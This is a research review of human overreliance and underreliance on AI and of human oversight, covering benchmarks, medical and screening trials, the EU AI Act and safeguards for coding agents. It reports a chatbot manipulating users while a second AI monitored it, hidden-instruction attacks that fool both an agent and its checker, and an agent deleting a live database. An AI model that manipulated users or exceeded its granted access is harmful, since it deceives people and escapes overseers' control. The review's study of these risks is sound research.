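*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) compared how people answer benchmark questions with a model's help and how the model answers them alone. It used 396 questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark. People had help from either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The tests of each model alone followed the usual method of giving the model the full question and asking for a single letter.

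Those standard scores differed by an average of 21 percentage points from the accuracy of people using the same models. Letting the models answer in their own words cut the difference to 10 points. In that format, GPT-4o was 25 points more accurate than Llama when the models worked alone, but people using GPT-4o were only 5 to 9 points more accurate than people using Llama. Users often left out part of the question, which made it harder for the model to help. But they also caught some of the models' mistakes, and Llama made more mistakes for them to catch.

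*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reanalysed these data and found that even a weak model helped. Working with Llama raised people's accuracy by an estimated 16 points, compared with 24 for GPT-4o. Llama's benefit would not be apparent from separate scores, since it got 39% of questions right on its own and people got 55.5%. The paper also estimated that people moved from a right answer to a wrong one on 12.3% of questions with Llama and 8.6% with GPT-4o.

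The results depended on who was using the model. People who did well alone tended to do well with AI, but at least 38% of the variation in skill at working with AI was unrelated to skill at working alone. People who were better at inferring what the AI knew did better when working with it, but not when working alone. A model could therefore score differently with two groups of users who knew the subject equally well.

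Results also depend on which questions are chosen. In older experiments by Bansal and colleagues, people who received an AI's advice did better than either the people or the AI alone. Riedl and Weidmann estimated that this would hold for other questions of the same kind when people judged whether reviews were positive or negative, but not when they answered law school admission questions.

The gap between a model's knowledge and its usefulness can be very large in medicine. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of common illnesses and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some used one of three chatbots, and the rest used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a health website.

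The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when the researchers gave them the full descriptions. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, and less often than people without a chatbot. Scores on medical licensing exam questions, a standard benchmark, did not predict how well users did. Some models scored above 80% on exam questions about an illness that fewer than 20% of their users assessed correctly.

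The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, so at least half of the people who saw one didn't include it in their answer. Following the advice wasn't simple, because the chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation and only about a third of the suggestions were relevant. The omissions may therefore not be underreliance alone. The experiment used models from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details or making clear which possibility matters most.

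Testing people also costs more. Chang and colleagues paid 650 people at least $5 each to compare two models. At that rate, testing all 86 models in the revised hallucination benchmark would cost about $140,000 in basic pay. The expense may help explain why nearly all the AI safety papers that Silva and Oduro classified used automated metrics.

### Benchmarks for how AI treats users

Some researchers avoid this cost by testing models for behaviours that they expect to encourage or discourage overreliance. Sycophancy tests measure flattery and agreement. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) test six broader behaviours that they think support people's ability to shape their own future.

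| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score of 25 models |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Has an unusual priority, such as a love of palindromes, that conflicts with a conventional benefit | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision and promises to act on it | 39.2% |
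| Encourage learning | Asks for help with a problem without being told the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship with the model | 33.0% |

One AI model wrote the messages and checked their quality, leaving 500 for each behaviour. Another model graded the replies, starting each at ten points and deducting for faults. In the learning test, for example, a reply lost seven points for giving away the solution.

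The test about important decisions comes closest to measuring overreliance. Anthropic's models averaged 59.5% on it and xAI's averaged 17.8%. The typical reply expressed some hesitation but still recommended what to do. A model loses points for this even if its recommendation is good, because Sturgeon and colleagues assume that people shouldn't leave such decisions to a chatbot after one message. That assumption is reasonable for a decision such as quitting a job. But a user who needed a clear recommendation and didn't get one might make a worse choice, and the reply would still count as a success.

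To check the AI grader, 468 people assessed 900 of the replies. The AI's agreement with their average score was 0.58, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average person's agreement with the others was only 0.32, so the AI was a fairly good substitute for a human grader. But these people were judging replies to somebody else, and nobody used the models to make a decision, so the study can't show whether a high score prevents overreliance. Sturgeon and colleagues warn against treating the scores as a target and suggest testing the behaviours' effects in randomised trials.

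Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) later tested longer conversations in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*. They drew 809 measures from 26 benchmarks and ran ten models through 48,540 six-turn conversations with simulated teenagers and adults. Some measures check for a helpful behaviour and others for a harmful one.

The models did worst on learning and skills. They showed the desired behaviour in 45.9% of tests and avoided the harmful one in 16.3%. In one conversation, a simulated student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis statement and an outline. The model first asked for the student's own ideas but, when pressed, wrote the entire essay. A single-message test would not have shown this change.

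These percentages don't show how often the behaviour occurs in everyday use, because the scenarios were written to put pressure on the models. Some of the tests of harmful behaviour may also be too strict. In a benchmark about intruding on users' planning, all ten models failed every such test, and the researchers say its scoring needs review.

Outside experts reviewed a small part of ImpactBench. Where several experts had rated the same conversation, the automated grader agreed with the majority in 83.3% of cases. The experts also assessed whether the conversations tested the right things. They considered the examples adequate in 20 of 33 assessments and were uncertain in ten. As with the earlier benchmark, researchers still have to find out whether people who use a low-scoring model learn less.

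### Whether simulated users behave like people

Simulated users could in principle also show what people do with an AI's answer, which would make reliance as easy to test as hallucination. Results so far are mostly discouraging.

Bean and colleagues repeated their medical experiment with GPT-4o playing the patients. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants did. The simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and illness, all ten chose the right kind of care or all ten chose the wrong kind. Their success at naming conditions in a given scenario was unrelated to the real participants' success.

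Wang and Hu tested the idea on reliance by giving the Rel-A.I. task to several open models. One small model never relied on the AI, while another usually relied on it even when the AI sounded unsure. The most accurate model was off by an average of 22.5 percentage points. Its predictions of how reliance would differ between subjects, such as mathematics and law, were off by an average of 8.3 points. Assuming no difference between subjects gave an error of 4.6 points, and the researchers estimated that repeating the experiment with new people would give about 3.5.

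Some models ranked the conditions in roughly the right order, but most of that accuracy comes from predicting that people rely more on confident answers. The largest model tested had 72 billion parameters, so more capable ones might do better.

Simulations can work for other purposes. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) used simulated people to compare AI systems that conduct interviews. On 10 of 12 measures, the results correlated strongly with those from real people (0.74 or higher). That makes the simulation useful for choosing between interviewers, but a high correlation is possible even if every simulated score is too high. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) examined simulated users of AI agents that carry out tasks. Results depended on which model played the user, and the simulations did not accurately show how success varied with a task's difficulty.

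Training simulated users on human data may help them match real people more closely. When Chang and colleagues trained a simulated user on part of their data and tested it on new questions, the correlation between its accuracy and that of real people rose by more than 0.2. This training still requires human experiments, and possibly new ones whenever the models or the tasks change much.

| Test | What it scores | What it misses |
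|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience | A model's wrong guesses | Whether anyone believes them |
| ChatBench | The accuracy of a person using a model | Changes in skill or habits over time |
| HumanAgencyBench | One reply to a simulated user | What a real user does next |
| ImpactBench | A model's behaviour over six turns | Effects on real users' learning and decisions |
| Rel-A.I. | Whether people rely on an answer they have only partly seen | Whether relying on it was a good idea |

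Rel-A.I. is the only one of these that directly records a choice to rely, but it can't separate overreliance from underreliance. ChatBench can separate the two for participants who answered each question before consulting the model, because the researchers know which answers those participants changed.

### What developers report

AI developers publish test results in technical reports and system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched such documents on seven model families, including GPT, Gemini and Claude, from 2022 to 2025. The developers regularly covered discrimination, harmful content, factual errors and help with cyberattacks or weapons. They said much less about addiction and loss of skill.

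The standard for inclusion was low. A topic counted if a document discussed it, tested for it or stated an intention to reduce it, so a document counted as covering dependence might not have measured it. The result also depended on the researchers' keywords, as it did in their search of conference papers.

Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that developers concentrate on risks that the law already covers and on problems that would put off customers. Few customers complain that a product is too easy to depend on, and a company that encouraged people to use its chatbot less could lose money. This explanation is plausible, but they present it as their own view and didn't test it. Developers can study dependence when they choose to, as Anthropic researchers did when they looked for users handing decisions to Claude.

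### Overreliance in incident reports

Incident databases avoid the problem of simulated users because they describe events involving real people. Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,339 reports from the AI Incident Database and gave the title and description of each to GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with identical instructions. They counted an incident as overreliance only if all three models classified it that way, and 147 incidents (11%) met that standard.

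The instructions defined overreliance as relying on AI without adequate checking, supervision or critical evaluation. They excluded scams that used AI to deceive people and technical failures in which nobody had neglected to supervise the system. They included harm caused by a lack of human supervision and cases where AI alone made a decision that needed human judgment. A company's removal of its human checkers could therefore be counted as overreliance, although Parasuraman and Riley would have called it "abuse".

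To check the labels, one of the researchers classified 100 incidents without seeing the models' answers and agreed with the models on 78. Judging by this sample, about 30% of the incidents labelled as overreliance were something else, and about one in six of the others did involve overreliance. If those error rates hold across the whole database, it contains around 310 overreliance incidents, or 23% of the total, about twice the reported figure.

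That estimate is rough. The researchers write that they drew half of the 100 incidents from those the models had labelled as overreliance, but they also report that the models gave only 37% of the sample that label. They consider the labels good enough to describe general trends but not to compare categories or particular years.

Ibrahim and colleagues plotted the results by year from 2015 to 2025. The number of overreliance incidents rose as AI spread, but they describe overreliance's share of all incidents as "sustained". Other kinds of incident became more common too, so the increase is weak evidence that people became more likely to overrely on AI. The database also doesn't record how often people used AI without harm, so it can't be used to calculate a rate of overreliance per use.

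### Why underreliance stays out of the records

Accepting bad advice can leave obvious evidence. In one example that Ibrahim and colleagues cite, lawyers filed a court brief with six citations that a chatbot had invented. Anyone who looked up the cases could see that they didn't exist, and the cause was clear.

Suppose instead that a chatbot correctly warns a lawyer about a filing deadline, but the lawyer ignores the warning and misses the deadline. The court sees an ordinary human mistake. The client may never learn that the lawyer consulted an AI, and the lawyer has little reason to mention it. Even if the conversation became public, an editor looking for harm caused by AI might leave the case out because the chatbot's warning was correct.

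Underreliance is easiest to find where a system keeps a log and someone investigates. After an accident, for example, investigators may discover that a crew ignored an alarm. Otherwise, finding underreliance usually requires an experiment. The Guangzhou researchers could count rejected advice only because they had recorded every prediction and knew the correct diagnosis.

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks that researchers and other groups have described, has a similar slant. It lists "overreliance and unsafe use" under human-computer interaction but has no matching category for underreliance. Because it catalogues what documents discuss, it can show how much attention a risk receives but not how often the harm occurs.

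### Proposed measures for conversations

Older measures of reliance assume that people accept or reject a single piece of advice, so they fit conversations with chatbots poorly. A person might ignore a chatbot's recommendation but adopt one of its arguments, or accept half of a reply and rewrite the rest. Ibrahim and colleagues propose several measures for these cases.

One way to measure reliance on an AI is to compare a person's draft with the finished text and calculate how much came from the AI, by counting edits or comparing the meaning of sentences. Researchers could repeat this after each turn to see whether an early suggestion shaped everything that followed. The calculation is easy to run, but it measures only how much people use the AI, not whether they should. Someone who carefully rewords a false claim from the AI would appear to rely on it less than someone who pastes in a correct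 paragraph unchanged.

Another approach is to track whether people check what they read, for instance by clicking on sources or asking follow-up questions. This could reveal careless habits even when the AI is right. But a person may not click because they already know the answer, and checks made in a book or with a colleague don't appear in the chat log.

For personal advice and other questions without a correct answer, Ibrahim and colleagues want researchers to look at what happens to the user. By their definition, users overrely if they use the AI's output and don't get the outcome they wanted. They underrely if they don't use the output and miss the outcome they wanted, which they would have got only by relying on the AI.

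Of the two definitions, only the one for underreliance considers what would otherwise have happened. A patient who follows excellent advice and fails to recover would therefore count as overrelying, even if no other choice would have helped. Fok and Weld raised the same difficulty with their two identical loan applications. Researchers could randomly give some people access to the AI and compare average outcomes, but this wouldn't identify which individuals had relied on it too much.

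Outcomes can also take weeks or months to appear. By then, people may have stopped answering surveys and the developer may have replaced the model. Asking users sooner whether the advice helped is easier but less informative, because people who have been misled may still give high ratings, as some did in Anthropic's data.

The proposal closest to an ordinary benchmark is a calibration curve, which compares how often people accept answers with how often those answers are right. Researchers would show people a set of answers that includes some deliberate errors, and could reuse the set with other groups. The curve would also capture underreliance, because the data would include correct answers that people rejected. But the method works only for questions with known answers, and planting errors in real medical or legal conversations could hurt someone. Researchers would probably have to use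 volunteers and invented cases, and volunteers who expect a test may check more carefully than they would at home.

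## Which forms of human oversight each field favours

Human oversight is how people monitor, check, correct or stop an AI system in use. Each field tends to recommend oversight that fits its own definition of failure. Human factors and HCI researchers focus on people who have stopped checking, so they try to keep those people engaged. Economists focus on people who combine information badly, so they ask whether a person, the AI or both should handle each case. AI safety researchers worry about work that people can't check unaided, so they use another AI to help people check it.

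### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people have to think about a decision before they see or accept advice. The idea came from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and "time-outs" interrupt snap judgments.

Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing with 199 people who looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a lower-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In some designs, its suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. In the three forcing designs, people had to click to see the suggestion, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds.

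| Result | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Got the whole answer right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Forcing reduced overreliance on the choice of ingredient by 0.36 standard deviations, a fairly small effect. For the whole answer, including the replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a drop that could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, people still did much worse with forcing than people who had no AI.

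Forcing also failed to improve overall accuracy. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions. When it was right, people chose the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without, though these are rough estimates from statistically adjusted averages. Forcing raised accuracy by 19 points where the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 where it was right, but the AI was right three times as often, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. This suggests that forcing led people to reject some good advice. Buçinca and colleagues measured overreliance but had no matching measure of underreliance.

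Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64). They also trusted these designs slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them, though these differences could be due to chance. People who liked or trusted a system more tended to do worse on the questions it got wrong. A company that chose its interface based on what users liked might therefore leave them more exposed to the AI's errors.

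Later results on cognitive forcing are mixed. Raees and Papangelis list it among the few interventions that improved appropriate reliance, and report that explanations based on examples or on the features the AI used had no effect. But Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, cite an experiment with 373 people in which three kinds of forcing did not reduce bias from AI advice about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?*, which classifies the roles people give to language models, cites work in which forcing increased automation bias.

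The type of cognitive forcing may matter. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One prompt asked people to look for the plan's hidden assumptions, and another asked what would happen if a step changed. People given the assumptions prompt accepted significantly fewer flawed outputs than those given the "what if" prompt, but not significantly fewer than those given no prompt. Underreliance did not differ significantly between the groups. In an adjusted analysis, the assumptions prompt was associated with less accurate feedback than no prompt. This conflicts with the simpler comparison, so the study is weak evidence that forcing helps.

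*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports a more discouraging test, in which 48 physicians, more than a third of them final-year students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing. In the experiment, its accuracy was 90% for the first ten sounds, then fell to 60%, 50% and finally zero. Half the physicians had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's.

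On the last ten sounds, the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so every mistake meant agreeing with the AI. Physicians who answered before seeing the AI's advice were wrong on 48% of these sounds, compared with 35% for those who saw the advice first. With 24 people in each group, that gap could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that forcing physicians to answer first helped. Those who answered first did think for themselves, as the design intended, and their unaided answers did not get worse during the experiment. But their confidence in those answers fell, and they doubted their own judgment more than the AI's.

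Only six of the 48 physicians mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. The problem should have been easier to notice because the AI failed suddenly and completely, unlike most real faults, and because the pictures in the last block were deliberately mismatched with the sounds.

Forcing can work only if people can find the error once they try, and if the effort seems worthwhile. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five studies with a total of 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task alone. The same is probably true of forcing, because a pause gives people time to check but doesn't make checking easier.

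Some HCI researchers have tried to reduce both kinds of error at once. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes an AI that gives reasons for its advice when the user trusts it too little and gives reasons against that advice when the user trusts it too much. In two tasks, users made the most accurate decisions and showed the least inappropriate reliance when the AI did both. The method depends on knowing how much someone trusts the AI at a given moment, which would be harder to establish in a busy clinic than in an experiment.

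Engagement also depends on what the job is like. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran four workshops in which computer scientists and psychologists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Participants often checked every answer, and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to concentrate on borderline grades or on the kinds of answer that the AI graded badly, which is close to the selective checking that economists recommend.

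### Sending each case to a person or the AI

Under selective delegation, a rule sends each case to whichever decision-maker is likely to handle it best. Suppose an AI reads 1,000 scans. It is confident about 800 of them and gets 98% of these right, while a doctor would get 90% right. On the other 200, the AI gets 70% right and the doctor would get 80%. The AI alone would make 924 correct diagnoses and the doctor alone would make 880. If the AI decides the 800 and the doctor decides the 200, together they make 944, and the doctor reads a fifth of the scans.

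Delegation is attractive because it doesn't require people to combine a scan and an AI prediction well, though in principle a doctor who saw both for every case could do better. In Agarwal and colleagues' radiology experiment, the best rule often withheld the AI's prediction from the radiologist.

The rule depends on the AI's confidence being reliable. In this example, the AI makes 16 mistakes on the scans that no doctor sees. If its accuracy on those scans fell to 90%, perhaps because the hospital bought a new scanner, it would make 80. The hospital could have a doctor check a random 5% of them, or 40 scans. That check would find about one mistake in normal times and four after the drop, so the hospital might need several rounds to be sure that accuracy had changed.

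Delegating easy scans to the AI also gives the doctor less practice, and the doctor may forget what ordinary scans look like. Bainbridge predicted this kind of skill loss, and the Polish colonoscopy study provides some evidence of it. The hospital could give the doctor some easy scans for practice, but there would be about eight fewer correct diagnoses for every 100 of these scans unless the AI checked them afterwards. If the hospital decided who reads each scan one case at a time, it would count these errors but not the benefit of practice.

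If the AI decides a case alone, responsibility has to lie with someone other than the doctor. Schlicker and colleagues suggest sharing it with hospitals and developers, who are better placed to notice a malfunction across thousands of patients. EU data protection law also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects, so some cases may need a person even if the AI would do better without one.

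Having a person review every case doesn't guarantee real accountability, though. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for harm without giving them the power to prevent it. A doctor with ten seconds to approve each AI diagnosis is in roughly that position, whereas delegation at least makes it clear which decisions nobody checked.

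### Using AI to check AI

Forcing people to think harder and delegating decisions both do little for someone who can't judge the work. Thinking harder may not reveal the flaw, and nobody can write a good delegation rule without knowing how often the AI is right. AI safety researchers therefore favour leaving the decision to a person but using a second AI to find faults, argue the other side or watch for suspicious behaviour.

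The debate experiments described earlier suggest that such help improves human judgment somewhat. Evidence also comes from HCI, where researchers have tested a similar design. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 people plan a trip and prepare a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes tried to manipulate them, for instance by flattering them or favouring a particular brand. For some participants, a second AI monitored the conversation and warned them when it detected manipulation.

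People followed 71.7% of the recommendations the chatbot steered them towards when they had no warnings, and 53.7% when they were warned during the conversation. When they also had to write a response to each warning, a form of cognitive forcing, they followed 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either other figure. Explaining the tricks beforehand did not significantly help. In this experiment, the AI checker worked to some extent, and there was no sign that cognitive forcing added to its effect.

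The warnings changed people's behaviour more than their awareness of manipulation. Participants could flag manipulative messages, but 80% never did, and the warnings did not significantly increase self-reported awareness. A researcher who measured only awareness would have concluded that the warnings failed.

The main results don't show whether the warnings also put people off good advice. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which mistaken monitors led people away from accurate information, so the risk is real. People can rely on an AI checker too much or too little, just as they can with any other AI.

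A checker may also share the weaknesses of the system it checks. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, point out that an attacker who can manipulate an AI by hiding instructions in a document may be able to manipulate the AI checker in the same way. If both models make the same mistake, the person may be more confident in a wrong answer than with no checker.

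### A screening trial judged by outcomes

Researchers can also judge a form of oversight by patient outcomes rather than reliance. Gommers and colleagues did this in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (January 2026), a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden.

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram there. In the AI group, a model gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms with lower scores, and two read those with the highest. The design therefore combined AI advice with a mild form of delegation, in which the risk score determined how many radiologists read each mammogram but the AI never made the diagnosis.

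Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and did not produce more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, though that difference could be due to chance. Interim results had shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload, according to a January 2026 report by the news service ecancer.

This is strong evidence for the whole arrangement, but the detection rate can rise even if no fewer cancers appear between screenings. The rate is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the cancers that appeared before the next screening. The two screening groups were about the same size, so the published figures imply that screening with AI found about 29% more cancers. Those extra detections would have raised the rate from 73.8% to about 78% even if just as many cancers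 had appeared between screenings. Some of the extra cancers might never have harmed the patient, and it will take longer to learn how many.

The trial provides little evidence about reliance errors. The radiologists may have dismissed some correct marks, or missed a cancer because a low AI score reassured them. Both errors can be common even when overall performance improves, as Skitka's flying task showed. The trial also had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists added. Nor did it test how well they would read mammograms if the AI were taken away.

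A health service deciding whether to adopt the system mainly needs to know whether patients do better, so it can manage without most of this information. But an engineer trying to improve the system needs to know which errors remain. If radiologists are ignoring correct marks, the marks may need better explanations. If low scores are making radiologists careless, hiding the scores until they have read the image might be better.

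### What Article 14 asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for "high-risk" AI, such as some systems used in education, asylum decisions and criminal justice. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to this work must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
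- remain aware of automation bias, which the article defines as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely on the output automatically
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

When a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, two competent people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

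Article 14 does not mention underreliance by name. The requirements to understand the system's abilities and interpret its output correctly come closest to addressing it, since someone who knows what a system does well has less reason to reject good advice. One could also argue that ignoring a correct diagnosis creates a risk to health, which oversight is supposed to minimise. But the article specifically protects the power to override the system, even for an official who overrides every correct recommendation, and it contains no matching duty to take good advice seriously.

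This imbalance is partly justified, because the act exists to control risks from AI and a doctor who ignores good evidence may already be breaking professional rules. But it gives developers a legal reason to address overreliance and no equally explicit reason to find out how often users reject good advice.

The rules don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that developers need were late. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as those above, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems already in use by then will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

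Critics doubt that requiring overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias will achieve much. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, observe that this is the only psychological bias the act names, although overseers are probably subject to others. Developers must make this awareness possible, but automation bias also depends on the organisation that uses the system, including how it arranges the work. That organisation must appoint competent overseers, but Article 14 doesn't give it a corresponding duty to address bias.

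Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the duty to be hard to enforce. Proving that automation bias affected a decision requires knowing what the unbiased decision should have been, and for many decisions about asylum or school admissions nobody knows that. While the law was being developed, the European Parliament warned that keeping a human in the loop would not always be feasible. The final act's explanatory text omits the Parliament's explicit account of automation bias.

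Students in the flying and prescribing experiments followed most of the wrong advice despite warnings about the software. Knowing that a machine can fail is therefore not enough to catch its failures. Laux and Ruschemeier sensibly want the technical standards to refer to the latest research on automation bias, but the results on cognitive forcing are mixed, so a standard could not yet prescribe a reliable remedy.

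Gaube and colleagues, including Laux, go further, citing Green's 2022 argument that oversight may not be humanly possible in some situations and pointing out that people can introduce errors as well as catch them. They therefore judge oversight by whether it reduces harm, and describe three increasingly demanding standards: people take over when the AI fails, detect its errors, or work with it well enough that together they outperform either alone. The last standard requires appropriate reliance, so a person who keeps rejecting good advice would fail it.

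Schlicker and colleagues' results show why the choice of standard matters. At the start of their experiment, the AI was 90% accurate, but the physicians using it were only 81% accurate. Later, when the AI was failing, the physicians did better than the AI but worse than they did unaided. They partly succeeded at detecting errors in those later rounds, but they never outperformed both the AI and their own unaided performance.

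Gaube and colleagues also propose several layers of oversight. A radiologist might correct individual reports while someone else watches for a gradual decline across many patients. This arrangement would suit the heart-sound experiment, where very few physicians noticed the AI getting worse. A simple chart of its accuracy would have made the decline obvious if somebody had been collecting the correct diagnoses. The framework draws on computer science, HCI, psychology, human factors, philosophy and law. Economics is not on the list, although economists have long compared the performance of a person working with an AI to that of each working alone.

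### Overseeing AI agents

Because AI agents act in many steps, a user often has no single piece of advice to accept or reject. Mitchell and colleagues argue that human oversight gets worse as agents do more of the work. Users have to approve so many steps that they stop reading them closely, which is known as approval fatigue. They also lose practice in the skills they need to judge the agent's work.

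Mitchell and colleagues cite Bainbridge and extend her argument about industrial plants to software. Their remedies also come largely from human factors and HCI. They recommend that developers interrupt users at a few important points instead of constantly, and that employers rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue and help them keep up their skills.

Most of the evidence in this position paper is about people who use AI, not people who spend months supervising agents. The same thing could plausibly happen to supervisors, but people who review an agent's work closely might also learn from it, and the net effect on their skills is unknown.

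For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers about how they supervise coding agents. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the interviewers. The developers described four kinds of oversight: setting rules before giving the agent a task, planning the work with it, watching it as it ran, and reviewing the result. The first two come before there is any output to accept or reject, so the usual measures of reliance would miss them.

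The developers interviewed wanted efficient rather than perfect oversight. Agents produced code that was hard to review, so some developers treated passing tests as a guarantee of correctness. This saves time, but tests catch only the problems somebody thought to test for. Interviews can't show how often this shortcut lets a serious error through, and developers with less experience or time may take more risks than these did.

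Wang and colleagues compared the safeguards used in 21 agent systems in commercial or public use with those studied in 59 academic papers, as of April 2026. The table shows how many systems used each kind of safeguard and how many papers studied it.

| Safeguard | How it works | Systems (of 21) | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope limits | The user sets which files, tools or networks the agent can reach | 16 | 4 |
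| Approval | The user approves or rejects individual actions | 15 | 5 |
| Policies | The user writes rules for the agent | 14 | 13 |
| Trust labels | The user marks which sources of data are trustworthy | 0 | 8 |
| Intent anchoring | Software, often another AI, checks each action against the user's original request | 0 | 5 |

Wang and colleagues' counts only partly support their conclusion that academics have concentrated on the two safeguards nobody uses. More papers concern policies than any other safeguard, and 22 of the 35 papers in the table cover safeguards that at least 14 systems use. The mismatch between research and use is clearer for approval and scope limits, which are the most common safeguards but have only nine papers combined. Much of the research on policies also concerns formal languages that most users couldn't write.

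Wang and colleagues also treat the companies' choices as evidence that human participation is more reliable than automated checking. This inference is weak because approval prompts are easy to build and let a company say that the user agreed to whatever the agent did. The researchers themselves report that a single coding task can produce dozens of prompts, and compare these with browser security warnings, which people clicked through more than 90% of the time.

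Scope limits are the safeguard closest to selective delegation, since the agent acts freely inside a boundary and needs permission to go beyond it. They are less tiring than constant approval, but users tend to widen the boundary and seldom narrow it again. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database, which Wang and colleagues link to limits that gave the agent too much access.

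One proposal is for software to screen the agent's actions and send only the risky ones to a person. This would combine AI-assisted checking, delegation and an effort to protect the user's attention. None of the 21 systems adjusted its approval requests to the level of risk.

Such a system would still need a threshold for what counts as risky, and a low one would bring back the false alarms that Parasuraman and Riley described in cockpits. A user who rejects many harmless requests will slow the work down, and one who gets tired of them may click "always allow" and stop seeing the dangerous ones too. A count of bad approvals would include the dangerous requests allowed this way, but not the harmless requests that were rejected.
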